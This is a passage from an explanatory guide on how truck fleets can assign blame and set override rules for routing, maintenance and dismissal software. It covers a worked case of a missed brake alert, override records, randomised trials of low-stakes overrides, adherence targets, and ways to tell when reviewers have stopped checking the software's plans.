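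The experiment created only mild pressure. People with the loan application rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for the others. The advice was always 6% below a person's own guess, so the results can't show whether accountable people made better estimates. But they suggest a risk for fleets. A technician who has to defend every decision to an insurer may follow the software because "the system recommended it" is an easy reason to write on a form.

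### Judging the decision or the result

A carrier can judge people by outcome or by process, meaning whether they decided sensibly with the information they had. Judging by outcome can reward luck, as with the refused pump replacements. A technician who skips 100 brake checks may never cause a crash, and the manager may even praise him for getting trucks out on time. If another technician does every check properly, a truck could still crash because of a fault that no check would have found.

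Judging by process avoids these mistakes, but people can follow a bad process perfectly. If technicians only have to confirm that they read the alert, they will read it and tick the box. Staff who know that nobody looks at results also have little reason to point out that the process isn't working.

Outcomes become more useful for judging decisions as they accumulate. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, though the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge. The forecasters had many scored results, whereas a technician may go a whole career without a brake-related crash. A carrier should therefore judge the decisions behind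 a single rare event by the process used, and use results from the whole fleet to judge that process and the manager who designed it.

People outside the carrier may judge an override more harshly than a decision to follow the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, the doctor got no similar protection from rejecting it and giving the standard one.

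*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) studied people who could punish others for selfish choices. They punished selfishness less if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and more if the person had gone against advice to be generous. The punishment was the same whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although people shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser.

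Both experiments suggest that following advice gives some protection from blame, although neither involved a fleet, and an override that breaks a sensible norm differs from one that avoids an icy road. A dispatcher who expects that protection has a reason to approve a route she doubts, so a carrier that wants good overrides has to judge overrides and acceptances by the same standard.

### One missed brake alert

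A carrier's maintenance software estimates the chance that Truck 12's brakes have a fault. When the carrier bought the software, the default setting was to notify the workshop about any truck at 5% or more. Technicians complained about false alerts, so the fleet manager raised the threshold to 20%.

One morning, the software puts Truck 12 at 12% and notifies nobody, so the dispatcher releases the truck. The driver does the usual inspection and finds nothing. At the supermarket, the brakes fail and the truck hits the loading dock, but nobody is hurt.

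The carrier then learns that its office had heard from the supermarket's staff the day before that the truck rolled while parked, and that a clerk had filed this as a delivery complaint. It also learns that over the previous two months, technicians had happened to find four brake faults on trucks that the software had rated between 5% and 20%.

The new limit was a mistake that the fleet manager could have avoided. Suppose a brake check again costs $40, and each undetected fault leads to an expected $1,000 in crash costs. By the repair rule, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 40 / 1,000 = 4%, so the original limit was about right. Truck 12 had a 12% chance of a fault, so the expected cost of sending it out unchecked was $120, three times the price of the check.

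| Duty | Who had it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the objective** | The vendor's designers and the carrier's executives | The designers aimed to reduce repair costs, and the executives relied on the software for brake safety without asking whether it was suitable |
| **Supplying the data** | The vendor for sensor readings, the office manager for reports from drivers and customers | The office had no rule for sending safety reports to the workshop |
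| **Setting the threshold** | The fleet manager | He raised the limit without considering what a missed fault would cost |
| **Deciding the case** | The dispatcher and the driver | Very little, since neither had any sign of a fault |
| **Monitoring results** | The maintenance director | She counted false alerts but not the faults that the software had missed |
| **Stopping the system** | The operations director | He could have restored the old limit, but had never asked for the figures that would have shown the need |

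The fleet manager deserves the most blame, because he made the decisive choice and could have done the calculation. The maintenance director comes next, because the four earlier faults were in her workshop's records. The vendor's share depends on what it knew. If its engineers knew that a 20% limit would miss most brake faults, and its support staff changed the setting without mentioning this, the vendor also failed in its duty.

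The supermarket acted as a customer should when it reported what its staff saw. It would share the blame if it had threatened a penalty to make a worried driver keep going. Customers also affect many ordinary recommendations. A customer that demands delivery between 7:00 and 7:15 has in effect set part of the routing program's objective, and should be accountable for whether it needs so narrow a slot.

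These shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. The maintenance director's failure to look at the records doesn't make the fleet manager's decision any better. The repair bill for the dock is different, because the carrier and the vendor must divide a fixed amount, and legal liability may determine how.

Small changes to the facts would change how blame is divided. If the dispatcher's screen had shown the 12% estimate, and she had the authority to hold the truck and the time to call a technician, she would have had both knowledge and control. If the driver had felt the brakes grabbing and said nothing, he would deserve more blame than anyone in the office.

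### Making the last person answer for everything

Many carriers could use a simpler scheme, in which whoever approves a truck's departure answers for anything that goes wrong. Because one named person is responsible for each truck, that person can't shift the blame to others and has a strong reason to check carefully. The scheme can work well when the approver has enough time, information and authority, as an airline captain usually does before departure.

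The dispatcher has none of these. If properly checking each truck and route took ten minutes, checking 60 would take ten hours. She could hold back most of the fleet every morning or approve the trucks unchecked. After Truck 12's accident, the carrier would discipline her and leave the limit at 20%, so the next truck with a 12% chance of a brake fault would still go out, with another dispatcher held responsible. The fleet manager would benefit from fewer complaints about false alerts and bear none of the consequences of missed faults.

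A carrier can keep the useful part of this scheme by naming one person for each duty in the table before anything goes wrong and giving that person the information and authority to carry it out. The dispatcher would still answer for anything she could have noticed and acted on in 30 seconds. If the carrier also wants her to answer for brake faults, it has to show her the estimates, give her time to read them, and let her hold a truck without reprimanding her for the late delivery.

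Sometimes an investigation will find that everyone acted reasonably and the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. The carrier should then not blame anyone, but someone still has to explain the accident to the people it affected and make sure the software is safe to use again. The operations director can accept that duty in advance, because it doesn't depend on being to blame.

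## How can a fleet set override rules and check that they work?

Before any recommendation arrives, a fleet should decide who may refuse it and what happens if nobody responds. It then needs records good enough to show whether the refusals help.

### Sorting the decisions

The fleet should start by listing the decisions its software affects. For each one, it should ask how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it in time, and how often staff are likely to have information the software lacks. The fleet can then let the software act by itself, let it act unless someone vetoes the action, or have a person decide with the software's advice.

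Automatic execution suits low-cost, reversible decisions in which staff rarely have information the software lacks, such as reordering oil filters. It still needs limits. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a pricing failure that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A fleet could set its software to hold for approval any order that exceeds $500 or is more than double the usual quantity.

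A staff veto over the software's recommendations suits decisions that staff can sometimes improve and can usually correct later. Staff need enough time to use the veto, so a plan that arrives two minutes before departure is automatic in practice. A person should make the decision if a mistake could cause serious or permanent harm, or if the software can't collect the most important facts.

| | Stop sequence | Brake alert | Dismissal |
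|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm from a mistake** | Usually some time and fuel | Possibly a death | Loss of a driver's income |
| **Can someone undo it?** | Often, during the day | Not after a crash | Only partly |
| **What people may know** | Closed roads, blocked docks | What an inspection shows | Why the driver acted |
| **Rule** | The plan goes ahead unless someone vetoes it | The truck stays in the yard until a technician inspects it | A manager decides after a full review |
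| **Who may override** | The dispatcher, or the driver on the road | Anyone may hold the truck, but only a qualified technician may release it | The manager, who can reject the software's conclusion |

The rule for the brake alert deliberately favors holding the truck. The software can hold Truck 12 without anyone's approval, and a driver can hold it without an alert, because an unnecessary hold wastes only time. A decision about a pump repair, by contrast, can still depend on its single-case threshold.

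A driver may refuse any part of the stop sequence for safety reasons without asking first. The software may flag incidents to a manager, but it may not start the dismissal process.

Each rule should say which job carries the right to override, alongside the fleet's wider allocation of duties. Some of a carrier's dispatchers may well make better decisions than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. But the carrier would need many cases to tell skilled dispatchers from lucky ones before giving the skilled ones more freedom to override.

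### What to record

A useful record of a decision links the recommendation, the action taken, the reason and the result. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for recording doctors' overrides, warns that even ten seconds of form-filling is too much when staff handle dozens of recommendations an hour, and suggests one or two clicks instead. The record must also show what the person did after rejecting a recommendation, so that the two choices can be compared. Results may arrive weeks later, so the system must be able to attach them to the original decision.

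Suppose the dispatcher moves a bakery from first to fourth in Truck 12's sequence and clicks "customer not ready". The system stores both sequences and the data used to make the plan, then records the resulting driving time, waiting time and any failed deliveries. For a brake alert, it stores the sensor reading, what the technician found, and any brake fault in the following weeks. For a dismissal, it stores the manager's notes from the review and the result of any appeal.

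The fleet needs records of acceptances too. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs with descriptions of how advisers used them. A fleet could log whether the approver opened the map or the inspection notes.

Overrides can also distort the software's later training. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a research paper, explains that managers' overrides change the demand data from which a pricing algorithm learns. Similarly, if a technician replaces a failing pump and the truck then runs well, a program that doesn't account for the repair may treat the pump's warning signs as harmless. The record should mark what would have happened to the old pump as unknown.

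### Why the obvious comparison misleads

Dispatchers tend to change routes on difficult days, when those routes would have been expensive anyway, so overrides can look wasteful even when they save money. Suppose 900 routes that ran as planned cost an average of $500, and 100 routes that dispatchers changed cost an average of $620, or $120 more. If the software's plans for the same 100 routes would have cost an average of $660, the overrides saved an average of $40 per route.

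The error can also go the other way. Dispatchers who override only on short, easy routes will look good even if every change adds cost. Adjusting for the weather and the number of stops helps, but it can't remove a difference that only the dispatcher knew about. The $660 isn't in the records, because no truck drove the rejected plans.

### Why experience may not settle the question

People may work with software for years without learning whether it makes better decisions than they do. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model a person who supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether patients need a biopsy. The person makes the best choice they can each time, and updates their opinion of the machine when they learn whether it was right. But they learn this only if they act. If they decide against a biopsy, they don't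 find out whether the patient had the disease. The researchers call this verification bias.

A simplified workshop example shows how learning can stop. An alert recommends opening up an engine, which costs $200 and saves $1,000 if the technician finds a fault, so the inspection is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 20%. The technician thinks there is a 60% chance that the alerts are good, meaning 30% of them point to a real fault, and a 40% chance that they are poor, meaning only 10% do. The chance of a fault is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, so the technician inspects.

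Suppose the alerts are good, but the first inspection finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the technician's confidence that they are good falls from 60% to about 54%, and the estimated chance of a fault at the next alert falls to 20.8%. If the second inspection also finds nothing, the figures drop to 48% and 19.5%. Inspecting no longer seems worthwhile, so the technician stops and gets no more evidence that could correct the mistake. With good alerts, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the first two inspections find nothing.

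This technician doesn't dislike algorithms and has made no error in reasoning. De Véricourt and Gurkan also find conditions in which the person hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. Under other conditions, the person may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. These results come from a mathematical model, so they don't show how often this happens to real professionals.

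*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an article from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, quotes Gurkan's advice that people should learn with machines "constantly, not just selectively". A workshop could do this by inspecting a random tenth of the engines whose alerts technicians would otherwise dismiss. In the example, each extra inspection costs $200 and has an expected benefit of $195 even by the doubtful technician's estimate, so the workshop would expect to pay about $5 net per inspection to keep learning.

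### Replaying old cases and reviewing them blind

A fleet can estimate how a rejected plan would have turned out by running the software on past days, using only the data available at the time, and calculating the cost of each recommendation. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) used this method on 94 past days to test software that recommends transfers.

Replay works well for stop sequences because the carrier has the addresses and many of the travel times on record. The carrier should calculate how long the software's sequence and the driver's sequence would take using the same travel times. Comparing the software's predicted time with the driver's actual time would favour the software, since real routes often take longer than predicted. But replay can't show whether a pump would have failed if the technician had left it in place.

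In a blind second review, another person reviews the facts of a case without seeing the software's advice or the first person's decision. For example, a second manager could watch a random sample of clips without seeing the drivers' scores. If the two managers disagree on a quarter of the clips, the first may have been deferring to the score, or the clips may be hard to judge. The carrier can find out which by having two people review the same clips blind and seeing how often they disagree.

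*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies decisions by how seeing the advice affects them. A decision is "always aligned" if the person would choose the recommended option with or without seeing the advice, and "never aligned" if they would choose something else either way. A "yielding" decision matches the recommendation only when the person sees it, and a "contrarian" one only when they don't. Suppose a dispatcher follows 90 plans out of 100 but would have chosen 80 of those 90 unaided. Her adherence is 90%, but seeing the recommendation changed her choice for only ten of those 90 plans.

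*Triage Score* (2026) describes a design in which people see the software's recommendation for a randomly chosen subset of cases. Researchers can then measure how people do alone and with the software, even though nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both ways. They can also estimate how the software would do alone. A carrier could try this by having dispatchers plan a few randomly chosen routes by hand each morning.

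*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm's risk scores. But the workers did not direct more investigations to children with higher scores, and used other information to choose between cases. The researchers therefore also estimated what would have happened if cases had been chosen by score alone.

### Letting chance decide low-stakes overrides

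The most convincing test is to choose at random which low-stakes overrides take effect. The dispatcher proposes a change to the stop sequence and gives a reason, but the system keeps the original plan for half of the eligible proposals. Routes in the two groups should be equally difficult on average, so the difference in their costs measures the overrides' effect.

The number of cases needed in each group is:

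cases = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if overrides made no difference, the test would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, at 80%. If route costs have a standard deviation of $300 and the carrier wants to detect a difference of $40, it needs 2 × 7.84 × (300 / 40)², or about 880 cases in each group.

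A depot that runs 60 routes a day and overrides 10% of them has six cases a day, so it would need about 293 working days to collect 1,760. Detecting a $20 difference would take four times as long. The carrier can save time by pooling depots, or by using the difference between each route's cost and its usual cost. If that halved the standard deviation to $150, about 220 cases in each group would be enough. The formula also works only if routes don't affect each other. If changing one truck's stops alters another truck's work, the carrier should randomise whole days or depots, and will need more data.

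*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of this kind run by the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm set discounts that managers could override. In the first trial, the researchers used forecasts of profit margins to identify the less promising half of the overrides, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. Prices rose by about 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit increased by 237%. One likely reason is that managers chose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm could adjust it to each market.

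The second trial covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their forecast. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. But blocking the more promising half of the overrides reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping. Blocking the other half appeared to increase profit, but not significantly.

A fleet could use the same idea to ask for a second opinion only on the overrides that look worst. But a forecast that lacks the dispatcher's private information may give low scores to the overrides that depend on that information. Zalando's trials were also too short to capture the later cost of unsold clothes, and three of the four researchers worked for the company.

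A carrier must never block safety overrides at random to test whether they are needed. It would be sending out trucks that a driver or technician considers dangerous, and could kill someone who never agreed to take part in a trial. The carrier would also have known about the risk, which would make its legal position much worse. It would also learn very little. If each blocked override added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, there would be a 41% chance of no crash among 880 trucks, and the carrier might conclude that the overrides had been unnecessary.

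The same ban should cover overrides that keep a driver within the legal limit on working hours, and a manager's decision not to dismiss someone. The carrier can safely randomise extra precautions instead, for example by checking the brakes on a random sample of trucks that have no alert.

### Advice that allows for refusals

Planning software usually calculates the best plan on the assumption that people will carry out all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that the best advice may be different when people follow only some of it. Their method needs an estimate of what staff do when they ignore the software, and of the adherence level θ, the share of the time they follow it:

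what staff do = θ × recommendation + (1 − θ) × usual practice

The program then looks for the recommendation that gives the best result from this mixture.

Suppose a workshop's usual service schedule costs $1,000 per truck. The software recommends a longer interval with an extra inspection halfway through, which would cost $900. If technicians lengthen the interval but skip the inspection, breakdowns raise the cost to $2,000. If they follow each of the two steps 80% of the time, the average cost is:

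0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × (0.8 × $900 + 0.2 × $2,000) = $1,096

The result is worse than both the old schedule and the new one. The software should recommend the longer interval only if technicians will follow its advice more than about 91% of the time.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested their method on a simulated machine that wears out. When the operator's usual practice was never to repair it, advice based on the assumption that the operator would always comply did up to 13.34% worse than advice that allowed for partial compliance. The loss disappeared once the operator followed at least 88% of the advice. When the operator's usual practice already included repairing a broken machine, the loss was about 0.5% if the operator followed at least 35% of the advice, and reached about 4% below that level.

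A fleet can ignore the problem of refused recommendations when each decision stands alone, because a refusal then doesn't change what the software should recommend next. The same is true where staff already make the best choice. Maintenance schedules and load plans need more care because one decision changes the options for the next.

At least in its basic form, the method treats every recommendation as equally likely to be refused. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) lets the response depend on the recommendation and the situation. That seems more realistic, since a driver may accept a 2-minute detour but refuse a 20-minute one.

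Software can also change the recommendations that people are most likely to refuse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a project by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses, where workers sometimes packed orders in a different box from the one the software recommended. The software did not account for items that fold or compress. When it adjusted its recommendations for orders where workers would probably overrule it, overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

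### Short tips

A single memorable rule is sometimes more useful than a complete plan. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) designed the program that produced the virtual kitchen tips discussed earlier. It compares people's past moves with the best possible ones, then picks the single rule that would most improve the final result if people followed it.

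In an easier version of the game with 1,317 participants, all the kitchen staff stayed. People who got the program's tip finished the last round in an average of 22.5 steps (the best possible was 20). About 35% of them reached 20, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. In the harder version, where the chef left, people with the tip did as well in their first round without the chef as people with no tip did in their fourth. They also learned parts of the best strategy that the tip hadn't mentioned.

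Bastani and colleagues also tested a simpler program that looked for actions common in the best strategy. Its tip for the harder version was that the sous-chef should plate twice. This was correct, but it concerned the end of the game, when little could still change. People who received the tip did worse than people with no tip.

A carrier might tell drivers, "On days with more than 15 stops, start on the far side of the river." It would have to test the tip in real deliveries, because it doesn't know the best route as exactly as the researchers knew the best way to make four burgers. It should also protect drivers' pay during the trial. Lee and Sinchaisri report that one player told the researchers that trying a tip had taken longer and cost the player bonuses.

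### How adherence targets go wrong

A carrier that has paid for software will want people to use it, and adherence is easy to count. *When to Commit and When to Defer* reports that accepted recommendations made up about 19% of the amount transferred in the first month of an older system's records, and 73% in its replacement's first month. The paper warns that a higher share doesn't measure financial benefit.

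Setting an adherence target can make decisions worse. Suppose a dispatcher overrides 13 plans out of 100. Ten of the changes save $200 each and three cost $100 each, for a net saving of $1,700. A manager then sets an adherence target of 95%, which allows her only five overrides. Even if all five are good ones, the saving falls to $1,000. It may fall further if she uses them on the changes that are easiest to defend rather than the ones that save money.

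She could also accept every plan on the screen and then phone the drivers with different instructions. Adherence would reach 100%, but the routes she chose would be recorded as the software's. Like ranking captains by fuel use, the target gives her something else to worry about without helping her judge the plans.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find that higher adherence never makes results worse if the software adjusts its advice to the adherence level. But they assume that the software has an accurate model of the situation, and a dispatcher who knows about a blocked dock is disputing that assumption. At the car-parts retailer described earlier, merchants overrode 71% of recommendations and reduced profit, so low adherence can be a warning. When adherence is low, the carrier should review the individual overrides to find out why. If a depot's adherence drops from 90% to 60% in a week, for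 example, the cause may be a failed map update.

### Signs that nobody is reviewing

The timing of approvals is a better clue that people have stopped checking than very high adherence, which may only mean that the software is good. A manager who approves 40 repair orders in one minute without opening any inspection notes hasn't meaningfully reviewed the orders. Other signs are approvals that arrive in batches at the end of a shift, or identical comments on very different cases.

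The carrier should also look at which recommendations people override. When a batch of sensors starts giving false readings, a careful workshop will reject more alerts from those sensors. If the override rate stays the same, staff are probably not checking the evidence. Even a normal override rate doesn't show that the rules are working, since people may be overriding the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

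A manager can test reviewers by putting an obvious error, such as a delivery scheduled after the customer has closed, into a few low-stakes plans. The manager then corrects any missed errors before the truck leaves. Staff should know that these tests happen. If a reviewer misses an error, the manager should first ask how many plans that reviewer had to approve that morning.

### Revising the rules

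The carrier should set a review date when it writes each rule. For stop sequences, it can review the reasons for overrides every month and correct any data that keeps causing them, such as the bakery's delivery hours. If a trial shows that changes to short routes usually add cost, the carrier can require a second opinion on those changes but still let drivers refuse for safety reasons.

A software update is another reason to check the rules. *Discretion in the Loop* notes that a rise in false alarms might change how much people rely on a tool, so results from before the update may no longer apply. People's behaviour can also change as they get used to the advice, which a carrier may miss if it measures only the first month.

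Fleets should review brake alerts and dismissals case by case, without waiting for a monthly average. When the software misses a brake fault, the fleet should immediately review the threshold and other trucks with similar readings. Most carriers dismiss too few drivers for statistics to be useful, so someone with the authority to reinstate the driver should examine every dismissal in which software played a part.
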